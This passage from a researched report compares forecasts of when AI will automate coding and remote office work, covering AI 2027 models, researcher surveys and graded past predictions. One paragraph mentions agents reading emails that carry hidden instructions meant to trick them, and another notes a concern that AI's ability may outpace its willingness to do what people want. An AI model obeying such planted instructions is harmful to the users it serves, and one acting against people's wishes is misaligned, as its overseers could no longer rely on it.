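| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

If AI saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026, Lifland's estimate of 42.5 months to close the remaining gaps would put the superhuman coder in early 2030. But the full model also assumed that AI would speed up research as the gaps closed, and it gave Lifland a median of December 2028. Jurkovic's median was 2027. FutureSearch's was January 2032, which its forecasters moved to November 2033 after considering factors outside the model, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*.

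FutureSearch endorsed the method, so it disagrees with Lifland mostly about the size of the gaps. The biggest difference in their estimates is FutureSearch's 12 extra months for work with vague instructions and no tests, which is also the gap most like the slow skills in office work.

Nobody had good data on that gap. Lifland guessed that taking away repeated, scored attempts would delay AI by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50%, because AI would have learned much of the skill while closing earlier gaps. This gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a middle estimate of 6. Jurkovic looked at METR's messier tasks, where AI was 7 to 15 months behind its performance on cleaner ones. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, so AI's performance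 might drop more than theirs without a score.

*Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasts based on a list of gaps AI has yet to close have a bad history, because people discover new gaps once the listed ones are closed. Researchers once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is. That is fair for coding, but the objection is harder to answer for remote work in general. The forecaster would have to add gaps for dealing with clients, judging visual work and learning an employer's habits, and no benchmark is as close to those jobs as RE-Bench is to AI engineering.

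Lifland and Jurkovic also tried extending METR's time-horizon trend. This method has no list of gaps between METR's tests and real work, so Lifland allowed for them by requiring a longer horizon. He thought the real job required a horizon of about six months, but he set the threshold on METR's tests at ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set his at only a month and a half.

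In early 2025, the best model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. If that length doubled every 4.5 months, it would reach Jurkovic's requirement in less than four years and Lifland's in about six.

### How the AI 2027 group came to expect 2027 again

Lifland's dates first moved later. In May 2025, he changed the benchmarks-and-gaps model, partly to account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and its median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The group later found a bug that had made AI's help with research grow too quickly, which put the median about nine months too early. In one example, at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, research would have run 3.06 times as fast as in 2024 instead of the intended 1.87.

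AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and its forecasts then began to move earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

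In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying only on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Their favourite measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

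Here *u*₀ is today's uplift, *t* is the number of months from now, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount by which uplift exceeds the baseline of 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

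If the automated coder required an uplift of 32 instead, it would arrive only about four months later, so the exact requirement matters much less than it does with time horizons. The doubling time matters more. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put the automated coder's arrival in November 2027.

This method doesn't need a list of slow skills, because anything AI does badly already lowers the uplift. But it assumes that AI will master the remaining tasks at the same pace as the earlier ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes Halstead's concern that uplift could slow down if AI's technical ability gets ahead of its judgment and its willingness to do what people want.

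Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast again in response to METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. With this level of AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

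They support the new date with several simple extrapolations. Most give the second half of 2027, but one based on staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These results are less independent than they appear, because METR's estimate, the staff surveys and the data on automated tasks all come from Anthropic. An error about that company could therefore affect most of them.

Even with the most aggressive settings, the group's model had also put the chance of the speed-up that METR's figures imply at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model was so wrong about the present, its forecast for 2027 could also be wrong, in either direction.

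Their 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 also depends on AI researchers fixing the remaining weaknesses within months, including weaknesses in work whose results take longer than that to appear. METR's evidence about well-defined tasks offers little support for expecting such quick fixes. The forecast also covers only what AI could do, and firms might take years to use it.

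### What surveys of AI researchers show

AI researchers have given much later dates in surveys. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their median answer was 2116.

If machines beat people at every task, they should also beat them at the tasks that make up a surgeon's job, so the questions don't support reading the 69-year gap as the time AI needs to master the last slow skills in each job. Both questions also asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap either.

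The wording probably explains much of the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Researchers asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to overlook when thinking about "tasks". They may also have thought that a job includes responsibilities and relationships that don't break down into tasks. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it shows that experts are much more cautious when asked about whole jobs. A forecast about tasks therefore can't be used as a forecast about jobs.

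The dates are also unstable. The median for tasks had been 2060 only a year earlier.

A newer survey, from December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to such a problem, found by its AI agents, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and almost 28 years before the median forecast. This suggests that expertise in AI research doesn't make someone good at predicting AI progress. But proofs can be checked automatically, so the error is weaker evidence about the experts' forecasts for surgeons or salespeople.

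### Reasons to expect lasting unevenness

Helen Toner argues in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. Toner is a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member. Besides the difficulty of checking some work, she gives several reasons that apply even to desk jobs.

One obstacle is that AI can't easily get all the information a job depends on. A programmer can paste code into a model, but one of Toner's colleagues, who manages research grants, has to use several awkward university websites. Some of the written guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. An AI trained to do this at Georgetown might have to start again at another university.

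Some work also involves people who want the AI to fail. A scientist using AI to analyse data has no opponent, but an agent that reads emails from strangers may encounter hidden instructions designed to trick it. Military users face enemies with much more money and motivation. Two jobs could therefore require the same skills, but one could be much less safe to automate.

Toner also doubts that a job is purely cognitive just because it can be done over video calls. An event planner can do most of the work online but still benefits from walking through the venue. An executive who works over calls has to manage people with conflicting goals and build trust over years, which is much harder than having a friendly text conversation with one person.

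She therefore advises against planning around a drop-in remote worker. Something like it may arrive eventually, but she expects AI to have transformed much else by then, and organisations that change how they work to gain the most. She gives no date. She stresses that AI's skills could stay uneven even if it eventually surpasses people at most things and causes great disruption before that.

Some of her examples are dated. In one, Google's Gemini model ran an online shop and reported software bugs when it had clicked in the wrong place. AI models have become much better at using computers since then. Her argument about information scattered among colleagues holds up better, because an AI agent can't read what nobody has written down. An employer could reduce that problem by giving the agent years of email and letting it ask questions.

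Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, was more pessimistic. In 2025 he expected a drop-in remote worker around 2045. He argued that each major new ability had required a huge increase in computing power, that several abilities were still missing, and that computing power couldn't keep growing so quickly for long. AI's progress in 2026 on long software projects and unfamiliar games makes the pace he expected look too slow, at least for skills AI can practise on a computer. His estimate came before those results, so it is better evidence of how much informed people disagreed in 2025 than of what to expect now.

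### Forecasts about work instead of skills

In November 2026, Lee predicted that AI would not bring other professions the massive disruption in 2027 or 2028 that it has brought to programming and mathematics. His main reason is the sim-to-real gap, but he also notes that lawyers, architects, salespeople and professors already use AI, yet it doesn't seem close to transforming their work. He adds that even software companies haven't had the mass unemployment that many people expected once AI could program as well as a person.

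Both Lee and Lifland's group could be right, because a model that can do any office job might exist in December 2027 and still have displaced few lawyers by the end of 2028. Lee's prediction is also hard to score, because he doesn't say how much disruption would count as massive. Freelance translators who have lost a fifth of their market, for example, might already call the disruption massive.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users try those products, and finally whole organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun,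 even in software.

Narayanan's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to develop factories that put power wherever an assembly line needed it, along with new ways of training and hiring workers. He sees treating AI as a drop-in worker as the same mistake.

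He also argues that AI's reliability has improved much more slowly than its ability. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Most benchmarks would give the same score to two AI systems that each process 70% of a firm's invoices correctly. If one of them always succeeds with 70 of the firm's 100 suppliers and always fails with the rest, the firm can safely let it handle the invoices from those 70. If the other fails at random, someone has to check every invoice.

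Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, an engineer would then be only 1.5 times as productive even if coding took no time. Kwa gives a higher estimate for AI researchers, that coding agents have more than doubled their output, but the two jobs differ and both figures are uncertain.

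Narayanan's framework, AI as Normal Technology, allows for an exception if AI's ability to improve itself breaks with the past. He doubts that this would quickly change the economy, because self-improvement would mainly help with work that can be checked automatically. His argument is strongest for industries with strict rules or expensive equipment. It is weaker for new companies that can build their work around AI from the start. If such companies take customers from older ones, an industry could change faster than any single firm in it.

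### Reasons to expect gaps to close quickly

Mollick argues that progress comes in jumps, because one weakness can hold back many tasks at once. Suppose AI can do 60 of a firm's 100 kinds of task and fails at the other 40 because it can't reliably check visual work. A new model that fixes that weakness could suddenly do all 100. But if 30 of those 40 tasks also require negotiating with clients, and AI still can't do that, the same improvement raises the total only to 70.

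The size of the jump therefore depends on how many tasks have just one obstacle left. Mollick's argument works well for freelance design projects, where a model that could judge its own images might fix many failures at once. It is less convincing for jobs like Toner's colleague's, which combine awkward software, missing information and personal relationships.

Some skills have also improved suddenly after a long period without progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, explains that forecasters can extend a trend only after a skill has begun to improve. It gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which AI hadn't yet improved much. About a year later, AI was proving famous theorems. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, a lack of progress didn't mean a long delay, but forecasters can't tell which skill will improve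 suddenly next.

The same report predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced less than the digital parts. Its forecast for drugs is especially cautious, because any drug that regulators approve by 2030 is already in development.

The leaders of Google DeepMind have also long expected the gaps to close, but they define AGI differently. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has for more than a decade put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. He means a "minimal" AGI, which can do the kinds of thinking that an ordinary person can. The AI in Lifland's forecast is much more capable and beats top experts at almost everything. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, wants AGI to be consistent as well as capable. In 2025 he complained that models could win medals at the mathematics olympiad and still make mistakes in school mathematics. By his standard, an AI with one glaring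 weakness wouldn't be AGI, so the slowest skills matter more to his forecast than to Legg's.

### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

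The table gives some of the forecasts he scored. The first two are his own, which were more bullish than most.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
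| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent, faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between it and the older, slower one. He also underestimated small gains in low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, and if progress continues at that rate, a later doubling takes it from 10% to 20%.

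Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the best score was 81%. Some forecasters had expected developers to train their models specifically for that test.

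*AI 2027* has held up fairly well. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. In August, the group thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, but after METR's report in November, the group put it five months ahead. Much of the change came from better information about AI companies, so grades for things outsiders can't observe are provisional.

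Other forecasts have proved too conservative within a year. In January 2026, Cotra gave about a 20% chance that the best software time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year. By November, models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

### Do mistakes about tests carry over to finished work?

Forecasters who underestimated progress on mathematics tests didn't necessarily underestimate progress on finished work. Most of the large misses in Todd's list involve mathematics and programming, which have automatic checks. Revenue and the use of AI at work also beat expectations, but people can pay for AI and use it every day without handing it a whole job. Forecasts of GDP and employment, the measures closest to completed work, have been about right.

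Some public predictions about work have been far too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are more likely to be extreme. But a correct prediction about a test and wrong ones about real work are what one would expect if slow skills matter more on the job.

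State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This larger record doesn't help much, because the totals don't show whether the wrong forecasts were too fast or too slow, or whether they concerned tests or work.

AI's ability to program has beaten almost every forecast. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated AI's programming scores and still have expected too much finished software.

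The Remote Labor Index allows a rough forecast based on completed projects instead. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026, so the odds of success grew about sevenfold in nine months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would complete half of the projects by about March 2027 and 90% by the start of 2028.

Part of that rise came from better tools and bigger budgets, and developers can't keep improving the tools or raising the budgets so quickly. If these account for half of the growth (measured in doublings of the odds) and then add nothing more, AI would reach 50% in about October 2027 and 90% in mid-2029. Either path is much faster than Erdil's 2025 forecast, and the faster one is close to the dates from Lifland's group. But the index leaves out work that depends on clients, colleagues or slow results, so even a score of 90% wouldn't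 contradict Toner or Narayanan.

Few forecasts so far address those missing parts of a job. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes one, that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. For example, an agent that fails 20% of the time at the start would have to fail at most 10% of the time by the end. That would be direct evidence that AI can learn on the job. State of AI Report plans to grade the prediction in 2027.
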